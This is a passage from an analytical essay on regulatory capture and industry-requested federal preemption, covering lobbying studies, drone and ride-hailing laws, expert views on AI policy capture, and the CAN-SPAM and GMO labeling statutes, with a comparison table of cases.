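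That difference shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, possibly because contested rules attract both more comments and more revisions. Most revisions were to obligations that no comment had addressed. Obligations that drew opposition also changed about as often as those that drew support (62% against 68%), which does not fit well with the idea that agencies count votes. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because only some groups have the staff to find and contest the obligations that matter to them.

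Fan and Yao could analyze only about a third of the comments on these rules, partly because many commenters attached a file instead of typing into the form. Organizations often attach files, so some obligations that seem to have drawn no comments may have drawn long, technical ones. Fan and Yao also had to guess from titles whether an individual or an organization wrote each comment, and their method does not distinguish a chemical company from an environmental group.

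A study that treated every comment an agency cites as a success would also greatly overstate what commenters achieved. Love (2026) tracked 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, according to Fan and Yao and to Tran and colleagues. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, and Love argues that they do so to build a record that will survive a lawsuit.

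### Who brings the evidence on AI

Some scholars worry about information capture, in which firms gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than it can check or anyone else can answer. AI looks especially exposed because developers know the most about their own models. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study testing one part of this worry. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and counted the evidence each comment cited.

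Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so firms may leave legal arguments to their associations.

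Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organization's work. Over half did so at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

These results make it less likely that firms are overwhelming regulators with research in public comments. They are weaker evidence about information advantages in general, because a developer can describe its own security practices without citing a source, and outsiders lack that kind of information. Tran and colleagues also did not measure what agencies did with the evidence, because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule.

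### Lobbying in meetings

Comments arrive late in the process, and *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, also covers earlier contacts in ninety EPA rulemakings on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, the regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

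The amount of contact does not measure influence directly, since officials can meet a company ten times and still reject its request. But courts expect the agency to respond to detailed comments, so a firm that sends hundreds of pages uses up staff time even if every argument fails. Some of the imbalance is unavoidable, because an agency that wants to know what a filter costs has to ask the people who buy filters.

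Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied the White House review of more than 1,500 draft rules. Lobbying during the review, in meetings where officials mostly listen, was associated with changes to the rule. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Part of the explanation may be that reviewers look for excessive costs, and businesses bring evidence of costs. An honest reviewer would then change more rules after meeting businesses than after meeting environmental groups. To tell bias from diligence, a researcher would need to know whether the changes improved the rules, which records of meetings and edits don't show.

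### Banks' share prices

Researchers can use share prices to estimate the dollar value of influence. Investors know roughly what a proposed rule would cost a bank. If the final version is milder than they expected, the bank's shares should rise when the regulator publishes it. Brian Libgober and Daniel Carpenter applied this idea to banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis and found that shares of banks that had commented on a proposal tended to gain relative to those of banks that had not.

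If a bank has a market value of $50 billion and its shares rise half a percentage point more than those of similar banks, its owners gain an extra $250 million, enough to pay for a large legal staff.

The comparison is reliable only if the banks that comment are otherwise similar to those that don't. Those that comment probably have the most at stake, so they would gain most from a milder rule even if somebody else had persuaded the regulator. Share prices also measure only the owners' gain, so they could rise by the same amount whether the regulator had dropped a useless form or a protection that customers needed.

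### Lobbying on legislation

Lobbying Congress for something new usually fails. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 Washington lobbying issues for about four years. Policy stayed the same on roughly six in ten, and the side with more money did not reliably win.

Money can influence policy even when studies find little link between lobbying spending and outcomes. Existing policy already reflects earlier fights, many of which the wealthier side won, so a group content with it needs only to prevent change. Businesses also often oppose other businesses, as banks and crypto exchanges did over rewards for holding stablecoins, and in those cases money on one side offsets money on the other.

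Lobbyists' influence is especially hard to measure when they try to block bills. Suppose an industry opposes ten bills, each with a 10% chance of passing if nobody lobbies against it. If lobbying cuts that chance to 5%, the expected number that pass falls from one to one-half, but an observer would probably see nine or ten of them fail in either case.

The finding fits the long wait for federal laws on self-driving cars and privacy. It also suggests that an industry gains a good deal if a law it requested passes, because the industry then has the advantage of defending existing policy. That advantage applies to the law's preemption of state rules as much as to the duties it imposes.

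Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that the share of major policy changes that historians credit to interest groups has not risen, despite a dramatic increase in lobbyists. Historians often credit advocacy groups, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. However, historians write mostly about major laws that passed, and a company may care more about one definition in a long law or a bill that died in committee.

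### Staff who change sides

Officials who hope to work for an industry may go easy on it, and former officials can sell what they know about an agency to the firms it regulates. Both practices are called the revolving door. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) point out that research on lobbying had largely neglected the role of insider expertise in agency policymaking, although most policy decisions and most lobbying happen there.

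Individual cases can raise suspicion of capture but prove little. In 2011 a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission left to join Comcast, a company the commission regulates, after a series of decisions that favored the industry. Carpenter and Moss call capture plausible in such cases, but they compare the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him.

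Patent examiners provide better evidence, because each one makes many similar decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications. The study comes unusually close to the full test for capture, because citations are an independent, though rough, measure of whether the examiners' decisions served the public. But it shows only that individual officials favored certain firms, which may never have asked them to.

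The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than colleagues who stayed, perhaps to show future employers their skill. So a count of officials who change jobs is not even a rough measure of capture.

### Choosing the level of government

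Two studies of young industries measured something closer to a request for preemption. In both, state legislatures overrode cities, rather than Congress overriding the states.

Yue and Wang (2023), in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries’ Venue Shifting*, studied small commercial drones in all 50 states from 2013 to 2019. The federal government regulates flight safety, but cities and counties had passed rules on privacy and land use. Yue and Wang counted 797 local bans across 27 states, most of them partial, such as bans on flying over parks or schools. The drone industry's four politically active trade associations hired more state lobbyists where there were more local bans, especially where the state voted more Republican than the places with bans. In those states, the legislature was more likely to dislike the bans.

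States with more of these lobbyists were more likely to take power away from their cities. Yue and Wang scored each state from 0, for not overriding its cities, to 2, for overriding them fully. Each additional lobbyist was associated with a 0.04 increase in the score, which averaged 0.09. By 2019, 16 states had overridden their cities at least in part.

A large number of drones in a state might explain both its bans and its lobbyists. Yue and Wang therefore reweighted their data using the number of very windy days in each state, since wind makes drones crash and crashes prompt bans, but wind gives a trade association no direct reason to hire lobbyists. This is sensible, but it cannot remove every other difference between states. The associations lobbied in only 14 states, so at least two of the 16 overrides happened where they did not lobby. Companies that also fly drones, such as Amazon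 and Google, may have lobbied there instead.

Whether the overrides hurt the public depends on how one measures the public interest. In a 2017 survey, 54% of Americans disapproved of drone flights near homes, which suggests that the local bans were popular. But elected state legislators passed the overrides, and they might reasonably have thought that hundreds of local rules would stop a useful service. A product's popularity also seems to affect whether states override local rules. Yue and Wang note that by 2020 more than 90% of states had overridden local rules on ride-hailing, but only 13% of states with fracking had overridden local rules on fracking.

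Ride-hailing also shows how much legislators copy from what firms give them. More than 100 cities had banned or suspended the service by December 2014, when Uber and Lyft helped draft a model state law through the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators. By 2019, 49 states had passed 86 ride-hailing laws. Their average similarity to the model was 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical.

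The match was closer where the firms had hired more lobbyists, but this effect was weaker in states with well-staffed, full-time legislatures, public hearings or more press coverage. Going from an average number of lobbyists to a very high one was associated with a 294% increase in similarity where the legislature held no hearing, and a 9% increase where it held one. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the 294% figure cannot describe a typical law. A similarity score of 0.68 can rise by less than half before it reaches 1.

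A copied law may still be reasonable. The model law required $1 million of liability coverage while a driver was collecting or carrying a passenger, similar to the rule for limousines. Before that, it was unclear whether drivers' ordinary insurance applied. Legislators who copied that clause helped passengers, though they may also have copied less useful ones.

### What experts believe about AI

So far, the evidence on capture in AI policy is mostly expert opinion and collected examples. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence the regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals.

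| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems officials take up. Academic capture is influence over researchers, for instance through funding. Cultural capture happens when officials adopt an industry's way of thinking because they admire the people in it.

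The counts show which channels experts think of, not how often each one works. An expert can name agenda-setting without being able to point to a rule it changed. Seventeen people are also too few to support fine distinctions, such as whether academic capture matters more than information management. The interviews are more useful as a list of channels to investigate. They predate the state laws on frontier AI and the federal bills that would preempt those laws.

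Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture. The most frequent kinds were attempts to shape public discussion and what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. Carpenter and Moss would not accept most of these as capture without further evidence, because a company that breaks a copyright law, for example, has not changed the law.

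People who fear too much regulation make similar claims with similar evidence. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rushed technology laws entrench the largest firms, and supports this with economic theory and historical examples such as the printing press and the elevator. The argument may be right about particular laws, but nobody has yet measured whether frontier AI laws have this effect. The oldest has been in force for less than a year.

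### Why industry support is weak evidence

An industry's support for a law is at most evidence of motive, which Carpenter and Moss do not accept as proof of capture. Firms also support laws that serve the public, because they want uniform rules, expect a worse law otherwise, or need a minimum standard that binds careless rivals. Macedoni and Weinberger find that larger firms favor stricter rules, but even that does not show that the rules were bad.

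An industry's support for a law can still be evidence of capture, depending on how often industries support laws they have not captured. Researchers do not know the real numbers, but suppose industries have captured 30 of every 100 new laws and support 27 of those. If they also support 28 of the other 70, then 27 of the 55 laws they support are captured, so learning that an industry supports a law should raise the estimated chance of capture from 30% to 49%. If they instead support 56 of the other 70, then 27 of the 83 laws they support are captured, and the estimate should rise only to 33%.

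Capture is hard to prove for Virginia's privacy law, even though Amazon wrote the bill and its intent and action are hardly in doubt. Johnson and EPIC would describe the public interest differently, and a critic would still have to show that Virginia would otherwise have passed a stricter law. Because the law gave Virginians new rights, it looks like weak capture at most, unless it stopped a stronger law from passing later.

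### Influence that leaves few traces

Critics of industry reasonably reply that the most effective influence happens before there is anything to measure. Yackee argues in *Ex Parte* that interest groups often have important influence before an agency publishes a proposal, sometimes by shaping its contents and sometimes by keeping an issue off the agenda.

Studies that compare a proposed rule with the final rule will miss lobbying that happened before the proposal, and they can misidentify which side won. Suppose an agency's staff first want to limit a solvent in glue to 20 parts per million. Manufacturers persuade them in private meetings that 20 is impractical, and the agency proposes 50. Health groups then send comments, and the final limit is 45. Judging by the public record, the health groups won, but the final rule allows more than twice as much solvent as the staff first intended.

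Counting revised passages or scoring the similarity of two texts can also understate the importance of a small change in wording. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the single word "new" could have decided whether California's law survived, yet it would barely affect either measure.

This reply is a good reason not to be very reassured by a finding of no influence on comments or votes. But such a finding can't count as evidence of capture either, because then every rule would be judged captured, whatever the record showed. Carpenter and Moss concede that their high standard may cause researchers to miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think people now allege capture far too readily.

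Better records would settle more of these disputes than better statistics. A researcher who could compare an agency's internal drafts and meeting calendar with its published proposal could see whether the manufacturers visited before the limit moved from 20 to 50, and read the reasons the manufacturers gave. Outsiders now mostly see such material after a leak, as with Amazon's documents and Anthropic's draft bill, so the known examples come disproportionately from companies that journalists were already watching.

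## Weaker, more uniform, more durable: the cases measured by the same baselines

Outsiders can rarely see how a firm influenced a law, but they can compare the law with what came before it. Of the five industries, only chemical manufacturers and stablecoin issuers have obtained a federal statute, and the stablecoin law does not take effect until January 2027. We can measure more with two older laws, on marketing email and genetically modified food. Both laws came about after an industry faced one strict state law and persuaded Congress to override it.

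### Marketing email

By 2003 more than half the states had spam laws, many of them aimed at deceptive messages. That fall California went further and banned unsolicited commercial email sent from the state or to a California address. Senders would have needed the recipient's direct consent or an existing business relationship (Archie 2003, *Spam Gets Canned*). A single unsolicited message would have broken the law, according to Mondaq's *What Does It Mean for You*, and recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. Because an email address does not show where its owner lives, national marketers would probably have had to follow California's rule for everyone.

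The California law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. Marketers lobbied Congress to preempt it before then with a less restrictive law, and President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003. The Act lets companies email anyone who has not told them to stop, as long as they use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address and provide a working way to opt out. DWT's *President Bush Signs CAN-SPAM Act Into Law* (2003) counted 36 states whose anti-spam statutes the Act preempted, though states kept the power to punish false or deceptive messages. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributes the Act's strong industry support to preemption. The National Association of Attorneys General opposed the Act and complained of loopholes.

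The Act was therefore stronger than earlier federal law, which had no general rule on spam, and much weaker than California's law. Its effect on behavior is less clear. In *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that spam had begun to level off, that most legitimate marketers were complying, and that enforcers had brought more than 50 cases. It recommended no change to the Act, but it credited better filters for the drop in spam reaching people's inboxes.

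Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, examined about 2.07 million spam messages sent to bait addresses between 1998 and 2008 to see whether spam changed when the Act took effect. The amount of spam did not change significantly, nor did the share of messages with an opt-out link or a postal address. The share with an accurate subject line fell by about nine percentage points, although that decline had started in 2002 and the software was poor at judging accuracy.

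Kigerl concluded that the Act had no influence on the volume of spam, but the data are too imprecise to show that. The estimate is a fall of about 12%, with a margin of error from a 55% fall to a 69% rise, so the Act could have cut spam by a third without this test detecting it.

*Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), a later analysis of 5.5 million messages, looked at enforcement instead. Spam fell in the months after trials and convictions increased, but fines made no difference. Kigerl wanted Congress to require consent in advance and let consumers sue, as California's law would have done.

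The choice between the two laws mattered more for legal marketing, since criminals who send spam from hijacked computers would probably have ignored California's law too. If 300 retailers bought a list with your address on it, California's law would have stopped all of them from writing to you. Under the federal Act, each may write until you unsubscribe, so you might have to unsubscribe 300 times. Legitimate marketers' high compliance is weak evidence that the Act works, because it requires much less of them than California's law would have.

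### Genetically modified food

In 2014 Vermont passed Act 120, the first state law to require labels on genetically engineered food without waiting for other states to do the same. Four trade groups, led by the Grocery Manufacturers Association, sued that June, according to Mintz's *Grocery Manufacturers File Suit Against Vermont Over GMO Law* (2014). The judge thought some of their claims would probably succeed but refused to block the law because the groups had not shown it would cause them irreparable harm (Covington's *Court Allows Vermont’s GMO Labeling Law to Go Into Effect* (2015)).

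Food companies were also lobbying Congress for a bill that would make labels voluntary and bar states from requiring them. The House passed one in July 2015, but a Senate version got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in March 2016. Congress then passed a compromise that made disclosure mandatory nationwide and preempted state labeling laws. President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. This sequence is very close to Vogel's account, since the companies accepted a federal disclosure requirement after failing to get preemption without one.

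Vermont stopped enforcing its law on August 2. In the one month the law was enforced, some companies had changed their labels and others had paused shipments to the state, according to IDFA's *Vermont Will Not Enforce Food Labeling Law*. Vermont's attorney general said many companies were now labeling their products because of the state's law (Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law*).

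The federal labeling requirement took much longer to take effect. The Department of Agriculture received over 112,000 responses to its first set of questions and published its final rule in December 2018, according to the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018). Compliance became mandatory on January 1, 2022. For almost five and a half years, states could not require labels and no federal requirement was in force.

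The federal rule was also weaker than Vermont's. Vermont required words on the package and could fine a company up to $1,000 a day per product. The federal rule let companies use a QR code or a text message instead, and the federal statute provides no fines. The rule also exempted foods in which tests could not detect modified genetic material, such as many refined oils and sugars.

Retailers and public interest groups challenged the rule in 2020. Patel and Luo, in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, explain that the Ninth Circuit ruled in October 2025 that the department could not treat undetectable material as absent. The court also ordered an end to the QR code and text message options, but upheld the requirement to use the unfamiliar word "bioengineered." It noted that the ban on state labeling uses a broader term, "genetically engineered." A bottle of oil could therefore be exempt from the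 federal labeling requirement even though states could not require a label on it either.

The ruling may change little about refined foods. The government told the district court that its error was minor and that it could readopt the same exemption on a different legal basis, according to Begley (2026), *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*. The department planned to finish the new rule by the end of 2026, with effect in 2028, and wanted to keep the QR codes and text messages until 2029.

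Vermont has about 0.2% of the US population, so almost all Americans gained some disclosure that their own state did not require. But that comparison understates the effect Vermont's law might have had, because companies that changed their labels for Vermont often sold the same packages elsewhere.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these two laws with the earlier cases. It lists crypto twice because Congress passed one of the laws the industry wanted and blocked the other.

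| Case | What firms asked for | In force, December 2026 | Against earlier federal law | Against the strictest state law | What states may still do | When reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions (1967) | One national standard | Federal limits, plus California's under waivers | Similar at first, stronger from 1970 | Usually weaker than California's | California may seek waivers; others may copy it | After 3 years, to tighten it |
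| Appliances (1987) | One standard per product | Federal standards, many of them late | Stronger | Varies by product | Regulate products with no federal standard | Within 5 years, to add products |
| Marketing email (2003) | Preemption of California's law | An opt-out rule | Stronger | Much weaker | Punish deceptive messages | Main terms unchanged |
| Chemicals (2016) | A credible federal system with preemption | The statute, but courts struck down one major rule | Stronger | Weaker where the EPA has ruled | Regulate most chemicals, since the EPA has ruled on few | Draft bills after almost 10 years |
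| Food labels (2016) | Voluntary labels with preemption | Mandatory disclosure, partly under revision | Stronger | Weaker | Copy the federal rule | Lawsuit after 4 years |
| Stablecoins (2025) | A federal license | Nothing until January 2027 | Stronger | About equal to New York's | License smaller issuers | Within 6 months, over rewards |
| Other crypto tokens | Oversight by the CFTC | No statute | No new law | No new law | License exchanges | No new law |
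| Self-driving cars | A national framework with preemption | No statute on how the software drives | No new law | No new law | Require permits or a person at the wheel | No new law |
| Consumer privacy | One law replacing the states' | No general statute | No new law | No new law | Pass and enforce their own laws | No new law |
| Frontier AI | Varied by company; mostly one national rule | No statute | No new law | No new law | Pass and enforce their own laws | No new law |

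None of the six statutes was weaker than the federal law before it, but in several cases there had been almost no federal law to weaken. The result also reflects which industry requests failed. The voluntary food label bill and the moratorium on state AI laws would have overridden the states while requiring almost nothing of companies, and neither passed the Senate. Carmakers got relief from California's 2035 rule in 2025, when 51 Senate votes were enough. The Senate's 60-vote threshold probably explains the strength of the six statutes better than any willingness by firms to accept duties.

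The email and food laws fell furthest below the strictest state's rules. Each industry faced a state rule that was about to bind it and got that rule preempted before or just after it took effect. The chemicals and emissions laws left the strict states more power. California already had emission limits and could bargain for an exemption, and the chemicals law preempts state rules one chemical at a time.

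### What a ceiling leaves in place

Even a firm that obtains a federal ceiling may face different rules in different states. A ceiling covers only the subjects Congress named, and judges decide what those subjects include. In *Powers v. Pottery Barn, Inc* (Benke, 2009), a California appeals court rejected a retailer's argument that CAN-SPAM protected it from a state law on the information stores may collect from customers who pay by credit card.

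The exception for deceptive email has cost marketers much more. In 2025 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's email law covers subject lines that mislead readers about how long a sale will last. By March 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than 100 suits against retailers (Mon, 2026, *Washington Amends State Anti-Spam Law*). They could claim $500 per email without proving a loss, so one misleading message to 500,000 people in Washington could cost a retailer $250 million.

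Retailers argued that CAN-SPAM preempted these claims, but several federal judges disagreed (Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026)). One reasoned that Congress had not limited the Act's exception for state laws against deception to traditional fraud cases, because the exception does not mention fraud or tort law (Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act*). The marketers who wanted one national rule in 2003 got one on consent, but these rulings let states enforce their own laws against deceptive email.

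The retailers got more help from Washington's legislature than from preemption. In March 2026 the legislature cut damages to $100 per email and required proof that the sender knew the subject line was misleading, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back*. The hypothetical $250 million message would now cost at most $50 million. States can correct their own excesses, which weakens the case for asking Congress to step in, although plaintiffs' lawyers are already filing similar suits in other states.

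Injury lawsuits survive some ceilings and not others. The American Prospect (2017), in an article critical of preemption, reports that in 2009 the Supreme Court let patients sue the makers of brand-name drugs over their warnings, because those companies can strengthen a warning without waiting for the regulator. The Court later blocked similar suits against the makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand's label. Whether a patient can sue may therefore depend on which version the pharmacist supplied. Congress can expressly protect lawsuits, as the 2016 chemicals law does, but courts have sometimes found them preempted despite such a clause.

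States can also enforce federal rules. State attorneys general may sue under CAN-SPAM, and states may copy federal chemical restrictions and food disclosure rules into their own law. A company then faces the same rules everywhere but is much more likely to be caught breaking them in some states. Waivers let a state set different rules, but they depend on the statute's test and the agency that applies it, so California has had much more success with waivers for cars than for appliances.

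### Why some bargains last

In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner treated laws as deals between legislators and interest groups. A group will pay more for a law that it expects to last. If a law brings an industry *B* dollars a year, the interest rate is *r*, and the chance of repeal each year is *q*, the law is worth

*B*(1 − *q*)/(*r* + *q*).

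At a 5% interest rate, a permanent law that brings an industry $10 million a year is worth $200 million. A 5% chance of repeal each year cuts its value to $95 million, and a 20% chance cuts it to $32 million.

Landes and Posner thought two features of American government make such deals credible. Legislative procedure makes laws hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal. Independent judges enforce a law as the original legislature understood it, even if the current one would prefer something else.

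The table supports the point about procedure. Congress has not repealed any of the six preemption clauses, though it loosened the one for cars in 1977 by letting other states copy California. The court record supports the point less clearly, because courts have upheld the statutes but struck down or sent back agency rules under them, including the methylene chloride rule and parts of the food rule. An industry that obtains a statute can count on its text much more than on the agency's rules, and in the food case this hurt the industry.

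Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why a law can last and still accomplish little. The losing side in Congress usually has enough votes to influence how the new agency works, so it bargains for slow procedures, narrow powers and easy court challenges, which make the agency likely to fail. Supporters add to the problem by writing rigid rules and deadlines, because they fear their opponents will run the agency later.

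Firms that request a law to avoid something stricter may also want it weakly enforced. The six statutes give some reason to suspect this. CAN-SPAM does not let ordinary recipients sue, and the food law has no fines. The chemicals law caps the fees that fund the EPA's reviews, although without the law manufacturers might have paid even less. But Congress often underfunds agencies for ordinary budget reasons, so a missed deadline does not show that anybody planned it. If Moe is right, CAN-SPAM may have lasted almost 23 years because it bothers marketers so little.

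Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that major reforms last when they break up the old arrangements and lead people to invest in the new ones. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the agency that had protected the old airlines and because new competitors built businesses that depended on open entry. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks but left Congress free to add new ones, which it later did.

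Patashnik's account helps explain why the same industry may defend one rule and attack another. Appliance makers opposed reopening final standards, probably because they had already paid to meet them. Chemical manufacturers have no such past spending to protect, since reviews of new chemicals add a cost to every new product, so they have reason to want the reviews loosened. Carmakers fought California's 2035 rule when they had yet to pay most of the cost of meeting it.

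In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 to see how often Congress ended them. They found that programs were not permanent, and that a program's survival depended heavily on how the party makeup of the current Congress compared with that of the Congress that created it. They studied spending programs, which need money every year, so regulatory statutes are probably more durable.

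Their finding fits the chemicals law fairly well. It passed with support from both parties, but they took opposite sides on changing it at a hearing in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026)). Congress has held five hearings on the law since the start of 2025, according to the American Chemistry Council. CAN-SPAM has survived several changes of party control, probably because both parties voted for it almost unanimously and neither has wanted to spend time on it since. The GENIUS Act will be a better test, because a new Congress with Democratic majorities meets about two weeks before the act takes effect.

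Six laws are too few to show that requested laws last longer than others. If one federal statute in fifty lost its main terms each year, 82% would survive ten years and 63% would survive 23, so the survival of the chemicals, food and email laws would be unremarkable. To show that industry support makes a law last, a researcher would have to compare requested laws with similar laws that passed over the industry's objections.

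### Two limits on any pattern

Firms ask for federal rules mainly when they feel threatened, and the public concern that threatens them also moves Congress. Suppose the public is worried about 20 of 40 industries. Congress tightens the rules in 60% of those 20 and 10% of the others, regardless of what the firms ask for. Fifteen of the 20 industries that worry the public ask for federal rules, but only two of the other 20 do.

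| | Industries | Rules tightened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry asked | 17 | 9.2 | 54% |
| Industry did not ask | 23 | 4.8 | 21% |

In this example, asking for regulation appears to make stricter rules more than twice as likely, although it has no effect. The real cases in the table have the same problem. California's smog or public worry about chemicals could have led to a federal law, perhaps a stricter one, even if industry hadn't asked for one. Comparing a requested law with earlier federal law or the strictest state law doesn't show whether the request or these other pressures produced it.

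The other limit is that a failed request leaves no rule to measure. Four rows of the table are mostly empty, so counting only enacted laws would miss most of what crypto exchanges, self-driving car developers and AI companies asked for. Bills are a poor substitute because they change so much before a vote. The privacy bills of 2022 and 2026 differed on the right to sue, and the three versions of the frontier AI proposal differed on state laws. The grade for a request depends on which version passes, and only versions that enough opponents will tolerate can pass.

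Firms whose requests fail can also gain in ways that a table of federal statutes does not show. Crypto companies and self-driving car developers have benefited from friendly agencies, and technology companies have benefited from the state privacy laws they helped to write.
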